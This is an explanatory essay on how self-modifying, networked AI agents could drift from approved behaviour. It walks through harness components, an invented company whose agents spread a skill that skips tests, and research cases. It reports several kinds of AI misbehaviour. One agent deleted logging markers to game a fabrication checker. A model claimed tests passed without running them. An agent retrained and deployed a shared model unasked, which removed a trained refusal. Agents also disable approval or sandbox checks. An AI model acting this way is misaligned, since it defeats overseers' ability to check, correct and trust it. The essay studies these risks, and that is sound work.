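# Self-modification, source-code access and drift in networked AI systems

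## The argument and the background it needs

Some AI systems can rewrite parts of themselves and pass the rewritten parts to other systems. Over many such changes, the systems could come to behave in ways nobody chose, and the changes could build up faster than people can notice and correct them.

The claim is that a long run of small edits, most of them useful at the time, can cause drift, a cumulative departure from approved behaviour that nobody responsible for the system chose. It doesn't assume an attacker or a hostile machine. How seriously to take the claim depends a good deal on which parts of itself a system can rewrite, so this section describes those parts first.

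### What an AI agent consists of

The core of an AI system is a model, a trained neural network that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds. People can copy and run the weights but cannot read them as instructions.

A model on its own produces an output and stops. To fix a bug in a program, it needs other software, called the harness, to show it the file, make the edit it proposes, run the program and report the result. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe the basic cycle, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, executes an action, observes what happened and starts again. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) expresses the relation as Agent = Model + Harness. Claude Code, a programming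 tool from Anthropic, is a commercial example. Its official documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

The harness contains most of what an engineer would want to adjust. Prompts are the written instructions that the model receives, some of which come with every task. Memory is the notes and records that the harness saves from one session and gives the model in a later one. A skill is a stored instruction or small program that an agent can load for later tasks and share with other agents. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take immediately, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Most harnesses also test and log the agent's work. Gertler and colleagues count eight components in all. They separate permissions from the sandbox, the technical barrier around the agent's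 programs, because either can fail while the other still works. A process inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the files there, and approval rules can't contain a process that has already escaped.

Unlike the model's weights, all of this is source code or plain text, which a person can read and an agent with access to the files can edit. An agent that rewrites its harness leaves its model unchanged, but such edits can still greatly affect what it does. In a controlled comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, one package of harness changes raised the number of programming tasks that the same model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. OpenAI reports that its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside their assignment can be more than a hundred times lower under the harness and prompt of its public products than under the harness it uses for research tests. The exact factor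 deserves little weight because it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments with a single evaluation. But if a better harness can make the same model behave far more safely, an agent's edits to its harness can presumably also make it far less safe.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, put the parts into one formula. They write an agent at step *t* as

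Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ),

where Θ stands for the model and its weights, M for memory and context, T for tools and skills, and W for the workflow, including the routing of work among several agents. After each task the system may propose updates, select one (or none) and apply it, which yields Aₜ₊₁. The subscript is the important part. Engineers who tested the agent at step 0 tested A₀, and by step 500 the company may be running something else under the same name.

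### Networked agents, and an invented company

Agents are networked when what one does can affect another. They can send each other messages, read and write the same files, or draw on the same library of skills. They can also depend on a common supplier. When the supplier replaces the model, every agent that runs on it changes the same day, without any agent sending anything.

Most traffic between networked AI systems has no lasting effect. A message that a job has finished, for example, is useless by the next morning. In this argument, "exchange" means only the passing of a lasting change, such as code, a skill, a note, training data or weights.

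A hypothetical company runs 1,000 coding agents that write and repair its software. The agents all run on one model from an outside supplier, and none can change its weights. Each agent can edit its own harness, and they all read from and write to one shared library of skills. On the first day, the company's engineers examine the whole arrangement and approve the way it behaves, which becomes the baseline.

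In the second week, one agent finds from its logs that a slow set of tests delays small repairs. It writes a skill that skips those tests for any change of under ten lines, and its jobs finish sooner. Other agents load the skill. One of them raises the limit to fifty lines, which also works well. Another adds a routine that splits large repairs into pieces of forty lines each. After two months, most of the company's repairs reach customers untested. No engineer decided this, and an engineer reviewing any one of the three edits might have approved it.

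The example has a modest number of agents by current standards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action those agents take before it is executed. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

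### The five premises

The argument has five premises:

1. A system can alter what determines its later behaviour.
2. Alterations pass from one system to another.
3. The alterations add up to a departure from the baseline that nobody chose.
4. The systems' own goals and tests do not stop this.
5. People cannot notice the departure and undo it in time.

If all five premises hold, the company ends up with 1,000 agents whose behaviour nobody chose and nobody is correcting. Dropping any one premise leaves a weaker conclusion about a more familiar problem.

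If agents could not alter themselves, every change to them would start with a person, whether an engineer, a supplier or an attacker. A bad update could still reach 1,000 agents overnight, but companies have long experience with this ordinary software supply problem.

Suppose instead that agents could alter themselves but not pass the changes on. Each would drift in its own direction, and the company would have many separate faults. An engineer could find them easily by comparing one agent with the other 999. When agents can exchange changes, that comparison no longer works, because an agent with the same fault as all its neighbours looks normal.

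The third premise fails if changes cancel out, wear off, or stay close to what the engineers approved. In that case, the skill that skips tests might still spread and do damage, but the incident would end, and the next edit would be as likely to repair the harm as to add to it.

The test or judge that decides which modifications a system keeps is called the evaluator. If it works, harmful edits never get into the library, and human oversight is a backstop. In the story, an evaluator that rejected every skill for skipping checks would have stopped the drift in the second week. If people notice harmful edits in time, they can restore an earlier, approved version, which engineers call a rollback. Drift is then a maintenance problem in which the company loses some work and some engineers' hours.

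Because of this structure, anyone who runs such systems needs to defeat only one premise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, recommends measures against several. It recommends that developers rule out changes to weights, test each new skill in a sandbox, and have a human reviewer approve it before it enters the working library. It also recommends keeping every old version of the library and running the agent through a fixed set of tasks at intervals to check whether anything has got worse. The invented company gave its agents no access to their weights, but it took none of the other measures after the first day.

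The argument is also easy to overrate because it needs all five premises to be true. To use a made-up number, suppose each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a reader can find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion is more likely false than true.

The premises also make one another more likely, though. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then lets a new tool write files, and finally disables the approval requirement for that tool. They call the pattern "progressive envelope degradation" and note that no single step necessarily shows the full loss of control. The first edit weakens the agent's own tests and the last removes a point of human review, so the edits that make up the departure can also disable the checks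 on it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues more generally that an agent that can change which edits it accepts can keep up its short-term performance while later corrections become less effective. Where that happens, 80% is too low for the later premises.

The first two premises describe abilities that existing agents already have to some degree. Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents already write parts of their own harness, and the review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) covers methods for sharing skills between users' agents. The review also describes the autonomy of such systems as modest in practice, with self-modification happening mostly in careful sandboxes.

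The dispute is over the other three. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points to work in which safety declined without any adversary. Chen and colleagues suggest that an evaluator might let this happen because success on one task is evidence that an update is useful but doesn't show whether it is safe to reuse elsewhere. They present this as a possible mechanism of drift and do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests this directly with a benchmark of skills that agents wrote after succeeding at one task and then reused on a later one.

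### Where the argument comes from

A version of the argument appeared in 2018, well before agents of this sort existed. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* for that year included ten "future shocks", short scenarios meant to provoke thought and explicitly not to predict. One of them, which the consultancy Oliver Wyman republished as *A Tangled Web* (2018), imagined "AI weeds", low-level algorithms that slowly choke off the internet, rather than a superintelligence that takes control from humans. It also imagined a growing gap between the code people have created and their ability to track it.

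Joelle Jenny, the diplomat who contributed the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* scenario, describes the mechanism in it. It begins with useful programs that optimise computer processes and clean up systems. Their owners gradually allow them to hide (so that they can run without interfering with antivirus software), to copy themselves, to move about in search of data, and eventually to modify their own subroutines. Jenny argues that programs that copy themselves with variations will evolve, and these programs also share what they learn with other algorithms. They end up filling memory and bandwidth in places where nobody can remove them. The scenario requires no malicious intent, and Jenny says the weeds would not end the world.

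Jenny's argument includes each of the five premises in some form, except the fourth. She does not explain why the owners' tests would fail to remove the programs, and tends to write "inevitably" instead of giving a reason. Her weeds also do their harm by competing for space, which drift does not require. The agents in the invented company, for example, take up no more room than they did on the first day.

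Geoffrey Hinton gave a much shorter version on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023. Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. Scott Pelley asked him what follows when AI systems write and execute their own computer code. Hinton called it a serious worry and said systems might escape control by "writing their own computer code to modify themselves" (CBS News transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI*, 2023).

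The remark states only the first premise and the conclusion, though people often quote it as if it were the whole argument. It omits the steps about exchange and accumulation. Hinton also seems to have had a different outcome in mind. When Pelley asked why people could not simply turn a malevolent system off, Hinton answered that such systems would be able to manipulate people. In his scenario the system persuades people not to turn it off, whereas in the drift argument nobody tries to, because nobody has seen a reason to. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, annotated the interview line by line in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He thought Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what is at stake.

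### Drift is not an intelligence explosion

Discussions of machines that rewrite themselves usually raise the idea of an "intelligence explosion." I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a human would set one off and leave human intelligence far behind. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* opens its discussion with this passage. The current version of the idea rests on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), whose many authors include Hinton, defines the explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. It points out that only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI, and that AI systems running in many copies at once could add the equivalent of millions more.

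An intelligence explosion concerns how much AI systems can do, while drift concerns how their behaviour departs from what somebody approved. The invented company's agents have drifted without becoming more capable. After two months they still run on the same weights as on the first day, and their repairs have probably got worse. An explosion could also happen without drift, if a laboratory's models doubled in skill every few months while its staff reviewed every change and each new version kept to the approved behaviour, though the staff might not be able to keep up with the reviewing.

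Evidence for Good's loop is therefore not evidence for drift, or vice versa. CSET notes that observers disagree about whether the present use of AI in AI research is the beginning of Good's loop or closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The drift argument doesn't depend on the answer, since agents that never become more capable can still fill a library with bad skills.

The two do overlap at the fifth premise. GovAI researchers warn that people may have little or no oversight of automated AI research, and faster change leaves less time to notice a fault. But the chance of noticing one depends on the pace of change relative to the pace of checking, so even slow change can be too fast if checks are infrequent. If each of the 1,000 agents made one lasting edit a week, engineers who reviewed them once a year would face 52,000 edits at the first review.

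## What self-modification is, and what access to source code adds

Self-modification, in the sense the drift argument needs, is a change that a system makes to something that will shape its own later behaviour beyond the current task. The argument's first premise is that systems can make such changes, since agents can't make edits faster than engineers can review them unless they can make edits at all. A looser definition would make this premise trivial, because any program that saves a file does something similar.

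The words "beyond the current task" narrow the definition the most. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), a blog post, describes Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while it works on a bug, adding tools as it needs them. If it discards the tools after fixing the bug, the next job starts from the approved version, and the agent has not modified itself. Keeping even a three-line tool for the next job would count as self-modification.

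*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), defines self-improvement as an update that the system itself obtains and commits, either to its model's weights or to the software around the model. Self-modification has a similar meaning here, but the survey is about systems that gain abilities, while self-modification also includes edits that make an agent worse or merely different. The invented company's test-skipping skill was an improvement by the measure of the agent that wrote it.

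### Five things a system can change

| What the system changes | Example at the invented company | How long the change lasts | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompts | A note that the billing tests are slow | Until someone deletes it or the harness stops loading it | All of it, in ordinary language |
| Skills and tools | The routine that splits large repairs into small ones | As long as any agent keeps a copy | The text or program, though its effect depends on when agents load it |
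| Harness code | A new rule about which actions need approval | Every later run, until a rollback | All of it, given a programmer and enough time |
| Weights | None, since the agents cannot reach them | Every later run of every copy | The numbers, but not what they mean |
| Programs that train a successor | None, since the supplier does the training | The successor's whole life, and whatever it passes on | The program, but not the behaviour of the model it will produce |

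How long a change lasts depends little on how technical it is. If the company's supplier replaces the model every few months, a one-line note that every session loads can outlast several sets of weights.

Readability, by contrast, drops sharply between the harness and the model. An engineer comparing two versions of a harness can see exactly which lines differ, but two versions of a model may differ slightly in billions of numbers. To learn what has changed, the engineer has to run both models on test questions, which cover only what someone thought to ask.

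Programs that train a model combine the two conditions, because a person can read an edit to the program but can't read the model it produces. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* describes a small project called autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains it for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, and keeps or discards the edit. The cycle repeats overnight, and a person can read each edit in the morning. The small model doesn't replace the agent, so autoresearch demonstrates the technique without producing a successor.

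### Reading, writing, running and deploying

"Access to source code" can mean any of four permissions, which a company can grant separately:

- Reading lets an agent inspect its code.
- Writing lets it change the code, or a copy of it.
- Running lets it execute the changed version, usually in a sandbox.
- Deploying lets it put the changed version in place of the old one, so that real work passes through it.

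An agent that can read, write and run its own code, but not deploy it, may produce any number of strange versions of itself without any of them reaching customers. Deployment is therefore the natural point for human review.

It is also easy to automate. *It Rewrote Itself* (2026) is a developer's account of a personal project in which an agent in an isolated environment opened its own source code, made two private functions public, wrote 63 lines of tests and submitted the change. It could not deploy the change itself, but a second agent outside the environment ran 236 tests, had a language model review the edit and promoted it to the project's main version. This took 56 seconds, and no human touched a file. The edit was harmless, and the only evidence is the developer's account. But the case illustrates that dividing permissions between agents protects a project only as well as the second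 agent's checks do.

At the invented company, each agent has all four permissions over its own harness and none over its weights. The test-skipping skill went into use in the second week, and this did not require anyone to make a mistake.

### Why reading reveals little and writing can change a lot

Suppose one of the company's agents reads every line of its harness. It learns which tools it has, which actions need approval and where its logs go, but not why the model prefers one repair to another. That preference came from training and is stored in the model's weights, not in code that a programmer wrote.

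Access to the weights wouldn't solve this, since the agent, like its engineers, would see only numbers. Access would let the agent copy or retrain the weights, but most commercial agents don't have it. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* notes that models that companies rent out over the internet, such as Claude and GPT, cannot access their own weights, while agents that run on downloadable models can copy theirs to another machine.

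A supplier can also alter how a rented model behaves without changing the customer's code. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an announcement in which Anthropic said it would make its Fable 5 model less effective on a small class of requests, using methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model. Anthropic said users would not see this happen and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objects to a model that silently gives worse answers to questions about, for example, the design of machine-learning chips. A customer would not detect such a change by auditing the harness.

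An agent with write access to its harness can delete the approval rules, tests or logging there without any insight into its own model. *Agentic System Self-Modification*, an entry in the security vendor Pillar Security's list of risks, gives the example of an agent that rewrites its code to disable logging or sandbox checks. The entry doesn't describe a particular incident, but researchers have recorded an agent that disabled part of its own logging.

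### One loop, step by step

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to improve coding agents by letting them edit their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The newer system instead tries the change and measures the result.

It starts with one simple agent. The agent has a model with frozen weights (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024) and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Everything else about it is Python code that it can edit. The loop then goes as follows:

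1. **Run.** The agent attempts programming tasks from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with automatic scoring, and the system saves a log of each attempt.
2. **Diagnose.** The system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent examines its own logs for failures.
3. **Propose.** It suggests one feature that might have helped and writes the suggestion up as a programming task.
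4. **Apply.** The parent carries out that task on its own code. This produces a child agent and leaves the parent as it was.
5. **Score.** The child attempts ten benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, fifty more. On the main benchmark the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
6. **Archive.** The child joins the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. The system discards the rest.

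On the main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. Its tasks require changes to existing Python projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The edits behind these gains look like ordinary engineering. The agents replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with one that could change a few lines. They also started attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a similar system in which a single agent both solves the tasks and edits itself. The paper reports that the agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. According to *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon*, that agent also began by replacing a file editor that overwrote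 whole files, a change "any senior engineer would make".

Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-modification contributed to the gains or whether the editing model alone could explain them. They had the original agent, which never changed, write every edit, and the scores rose early and then levelled off. When the improved agents wrote the edits, the scores kept rising.

In a second test, the researchers took the harness that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with other models. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the original harness solved 23.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 19.0% and 59.5%. Nobody could have worked out from the code that the same edits would add 10 percentage points with one model and about 40 with the other, or that they would reverse which model did better.

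The result firmly supports the first premise, but within limits. These agents altered what determined their later behaviour, and the alterations lasted. But they never changed their weights, the archive rules or the procedure for choosing parents, and the researchers kept them in sandboxes and did not deploy them in real development work. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply source-level rewriting to autonomous agents more generally because, they argue, such systems stay largely static after deployment and don't learn from their users.

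### An agent that removed the evidence

The logging case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would write out a command to run some tests, then report that all six had passed, though it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of fixing this.

To measure progress, they had the harness put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent's score, averaged over three programming tasks, ranged from 0 to 2, with higher scores for less fabrication.

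Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 by legitimate means, such as detecting invented output and stripping it from the text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits to its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Without the markers, the checker could no longer detect the underlying fault, which remained.

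A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a "structured format", so a busy reviewer could take it for tidying rather than sabotage. The code doesn't show whether the model was trying to cheat or simply preferred a neater log, and the drift argument holds in either case.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. Reading the evaluator's code therefore seems to make gaming more likely. But the agent with the perfect score couldn't see the functions and needed only write access to its own logging. This is a single example from an experiment that rewarded a single number, so it shows that such gaming can happen but is little evidence of how often it would.

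### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's logs into a proposed edit, and no agent could change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed that restriction in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Because the meta agent is part of the program, it can also edit itself.

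This mattered most outside programming, because an agent that gets better at judging research papers does not also get better at editing its own code, as it would if it got better at coding. The researchers tested their system on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and on writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot.

| System | Predicting paper acceptance | Robot rewards |
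|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The figures are median scores on tasks that the agents had not seen. The rise from 0.0 somewhat overstates the system's progress, because the starting agent scored nothing on papers for failing to give its answers in the required format. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning that format. The lead over the hand-adapted version is too small to rule out chance, so the editable procedure seems to have done about as well as the engineers who had adapted the older system.

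The stronger evidence concerns the meta agents themselves. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on papers and robots, froze their meta agents, and had them build graders for a new subject, olympiad mathematics. The best graders' scores rose from 0.0 to 0.630 within 50 rounds, while the original meta agent produced a median gain of zero in the same number of rounds. Moving only the meta agent to the new subject kept almost all of the benefit (0.620), while moving only the task agent kept little of it (0.100). The meta agents had added to themselves, among other things, a tracker of past scores and a memory of which edits had worked.

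The advantage shrank in longer runs where everything could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with this earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could again be due to chance. The researchers say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

A hyperagent can alter how it looks for its own faults, which matters for drift because if the new method overlooks some kind of fault, later edits will tend to leave that fault in place. The evaluation remains as a check, since Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed, along with the weights and, in their main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. They regard this as helpful for stability and safety but also as a limitation to remove in future work, and they report preliminary attempts to let the system improve the parent rule too.

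### Edits that reach the weights

Systems that change their own weights also exist, though most do it indirectly. In SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), which Adam Zweiger and colleagues released in June 2025, the model writes its own training data and then trains on it (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Given a passage to learn, the model might write a list of the passage's implications. An ordinary training program then adjusts the weights to fit this text, which is called a "self-edit". The researchers test the model after trial edits and reinforce the kind that raised its score, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

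The model in SEAL writes only the text of each self-edit, and the training program computes the new weights from it. A person can therefore read every self-edit and still not know everything it did to the model.

In SEAL, people also designed the update method. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could use feedback from its tasks to decide how to update its weights. They ran only one round of self-improvement to keep the problem tractable, so their experiment cannot show whether such changes build up over several rounds.

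Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues claim a more direct form of self-modification in a preprint of November 2026. According to the Rio Times, a model with 27 billion weights examined its own weights and wrote code to change some of them, with the training tools switched off. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Of three smaller models in the same family, one made no edit and two made random changes that broke them. Each session started from the original weights, so changes did not accumulate. The claim needs caution because the preprint had not been peer reviewed, and the automated newsroom that produced the article found no independent replication.

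### A repair that replaced the model

In all these cases, researchers set out to build a system that would change itself. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security lab Irregular in September 2026, instead concerns an agent that had an ordinary job to do.

The lab ran two instances of one downloadable model. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen. The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language the lab had made up, and at first it got 0% of the test queries right. The lab told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers and asked it to make the application handle their queries. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment.

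The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it further on kelp and put the new version in place of the old. Both roles drew on the same stored weights. From then on, the application and every future instance of the coding agent ran on a model that the agent had changed. (TechRadar describes the agent as changing the model it was using itself. Irregular is more exact, and refers to future instances.)

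The change also had effects unrelated to kelp. The lab had planted six made-up private values in material that the agent could train on, and TechRadar reports that the new model could reproduce three of them, including a fake access key. In a related test, retraining removed a refusal that the lab had deliberately taught the model.

How much this proves depends on how easy the lab had made it for the agent to retrain the model. The lab gave the agent the weights, the training tools and the means to deploy, and so all four permissions over the model. It also chose a problem that retraining could sensibly solve, since no model could already know an invented language. Irregular found that agents proposed retraining more often when the weights and tools were accessible, and less often when the application itself had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task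 or the files suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

Even so, the experiment weakens a reassuring reading of the first premise, that systems modify themselves only where somebody has built a loop for it. Irregular points out that training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering, but combining them makes a lasting change that nobody separately approved. The same thing could not happen at the invented company, but it could at a company that hosts its own model.

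The lab's term "agentic self-modification" is narrower than the meaning used here, because it covers only changes to the deployed model that nobody explicitly requested. The Darwin Gödel Machine's changes would meet neither condition. For studying drift, it seems better to include requested changes, because engineers can request every edit in a series without choosing the overall result.

### Three hard cases

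An agent that edits no code can still modify itself by writing notes, but only if the harness gives the model those notes at the start of later jobs, where they shape what it does. This definition includes every chatbot that remembers a user's name, and most such notes matter little, but a definition that left notes out would miss important cases. One hyperagent recorded that an earlier edit had over-corrected, so that its paper reviewer now accepted 94% of submissions. It then rewrote the reviewer's instructions with clear grounds for rejection. The note helped the agent choose its next edit and repair a fault.

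Editing a configuration file is self-modification if the file controls the agent's own behaviour. A coding agent modifies itself when it edits the file its own harness reads at startup, but not when it edits the settings of a customer's website as part of its job. Pillar Security likewise counts changes to configuration as self-modification, along with changes to source code and memory. A one-word edit that changes "approval required" from "yes" to "no" may matter more than a thousand new lines in a file viewer. If 1,000 agents read the same configuration file, the edit changes all of them.

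The hardest case is a laboratory whose model writes most of the code for its successor while people review the work. Anthropic, with its tens of thousands of research and engineering agents, is at least part of the way there. Strictly, the model does not modify itself, because its own weights stay the same and the results go into a different model. But a definition that strict would exclude the route by which an AI system could have its largest effect on later ones. It makes more sense to treat the line of models as the system and ask who holds which permission. In this laboratory, the model writes the code and people decide what to run and deploy, so the line of models only partly changes itself and the first premise only partly holds.

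The size of that part depends on how carefully people review the code. If reviewers regularly send code back, people are still choosing what the successor will be. If they approve nearly everything because they have no time to read it, the model nearly has permission to deploy, although no one granted it. The rate at which reviewers reject or rewrite the model's code would be better evidence of the difference than an organisation chart, which would look the same in both cases. But a low rate could mean either that the code is good or that the reviewers are tired.

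## How changes pass from one AI system to another

The second premise is that alterations pass from one system to another, and only exchanges count as passing them on. Two of the invented company's agents make an exchange when one writes that the billing tests are slow and best skipped, and the other saves that sentence where its harness will load it at the start of every job. A message that the billing tests are running is not an exchange, because it affects only a single job.

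The two cases differ in what the receiver does with the text. Chen and colleagues distinguish storing an item from activating it, because a system may keep a document or remember a preference without having permission to treat it as an instruction. A stored item can also lie unused for weeks and then affect a decision when the harness retrieves it. An exchange therefore requires the receiver to keep something and something later to bring it into use, and blocking either step stops it. But an engineer who checks the agent on the day the note arrives may find its behaviour unchanged and conclude too early that nothing has passed.

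Lasting changes have four main routes between AI systems:

| Route | What passes | What the receiver must do | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code and skills | A program, an edit or an instruction | Load it, or write its own version | Review before entry, or a missing tool or permission |
| Shared notes and memory | Ordinary text | Read it and act on it | A harness that never retrieves it, or advice that doesn't fit the receiver's job |
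| Training data | Another model's outputs | Train on them | Frozen weights, or models of different origin |
| Weights | The numbers themselves | Run them, or merge them with its own | No access, too little memory, or incompatible models |

### Shared code and skills

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents edit their own code. A child agent inherits its parent's edits but cannot use improvements from other branches. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let branches share improvements and measured the effect of sharing.

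Their system chooses two parents at a time, ranking agents by

score = α√n,

where α is an agent's performance on coding tasks and n is its novelty, meaning how much the set of tasks it solves differs, on average, from the sets that its four most similar neighbours solve. The square root keeps novelty from outweighing performance. From each parent the system collects the edits made to its code, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the result. Both parents then get the whole pool. A model reads the pool and suggests changes to the agent's tools, prompts or way of working, and the agent writes them into its own code. The child joins the archive on much the same terms as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

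A receiving agent in this system learns what another agent did and writes a version that fits its own code, instead of simply copying it. The resulting child agent must then pass a test, which checks whether it still works but not whether it behaves as anybody approved.

For comparison, Weng and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models and no sharing. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of changes to existing Python projects, each system produced 60 agents. The best agent from the sharing system solved 71.0% of the tasks and the best from the isolated one 56.7%. On Polyglot, the benchmark in several programming languages, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%. (Both systems used newer models than the original Darwin Gödel Machine did, so its scores are not a fair comparison.)

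The agents' ancestry matters more for the second premise than their scores do. The best agent in the sharing system had drawn on 17 earlier agents, and the best isolated agent on 9. When Weng and colleagues counted the ancestors of each system's five best agents together, they found 18 in the sharing system and 16 in the isolated one. The isolated branches had drawn on nearly as much earlier work between them, but no single agent had the benefit of it all. The best sharing agent also had eight of the nine tools that drove most of the improvement, while the best isolated agent had five. Other isolated agents had found the remaining four, but those tools did not spread to other branches.

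Sharing also spread repairs. The researchers planted bugs in agents and paired each faulty agent with a healthy one. Over five trials, the pairs needed an average of 1.4 rounds to fix the bug, while faulty agents working alone needed 5. This counts against the drift argument, because a network that carries bad edits can also carry corrections. But sharing probably helps less with the faults that drift involves. A planted bug makes an agent fail at tasks, and the agent can learn how to succeed from a healthy neighbour's log. The invented company's test-skipping skill makes jobs finish sooner, so an agent without it looks like the one that needs repair.

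The experiment measured performance but not safety. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the process might lead in directions people did not intend, or produce edits so tangled that nobody fully understands the result. They found that the useful edits mostly changed tools and workflow, and that the best agent kept its advantage over the starting agent when they swapped in other GPT and Claude models. A company that buys models from several suppliers should therefore not count on that variety to stop a skill from spreading.

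Receiving a change takes fewer steps with the invented company's library than it did in this system. An agent finds a skill and loads it without rewriting or testing it. If the library is public, a stranger may also have written the skill. In 2026, attackers placed malicious entries in public skill libraries for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

Such contamination is primarily a security problem, but it also shows that a library's review process has failed. If malicious code gets through review, even though it contains something a reviewer would reject on sight, a well-meant skill that skips a few tests presumably will too, because there is less to notice. Chen and colleagues observe that the same content can be harmless while it is only part of a conversation, unsafe as a permanent memory, and a critical risk once an agent has compiled it into a skill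 that can use tools. A reviewer who checks only whether the text looks harmful will miss this increase in risk.

### Shared notes and memory

A note needs no installation. If the harness shows it to the model at the right moment, the model may follow it.

In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether small models might soon spread by themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. In one experiment, they asked instances of Qwen3.5-9B, a small downloadable model, to get a model running on various kinds of hardware, and let each generation of instances read notes from the previous one. According to Digital Trends, the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

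The 84% success rate is probably the high end of the result. *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, gives the rate with predecessors' records as 61–84%. Even at 61%, the records improved the success rate by 16 percentage points without any change to the model's weights.

Experts criticized the study as soon as it appeared. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with a good deal of "vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the scenario reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). In Engadget's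 *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, said that the network in the test was an emulation, that the break-in was trivial, and that "self-replicating" was something of a misnomer.

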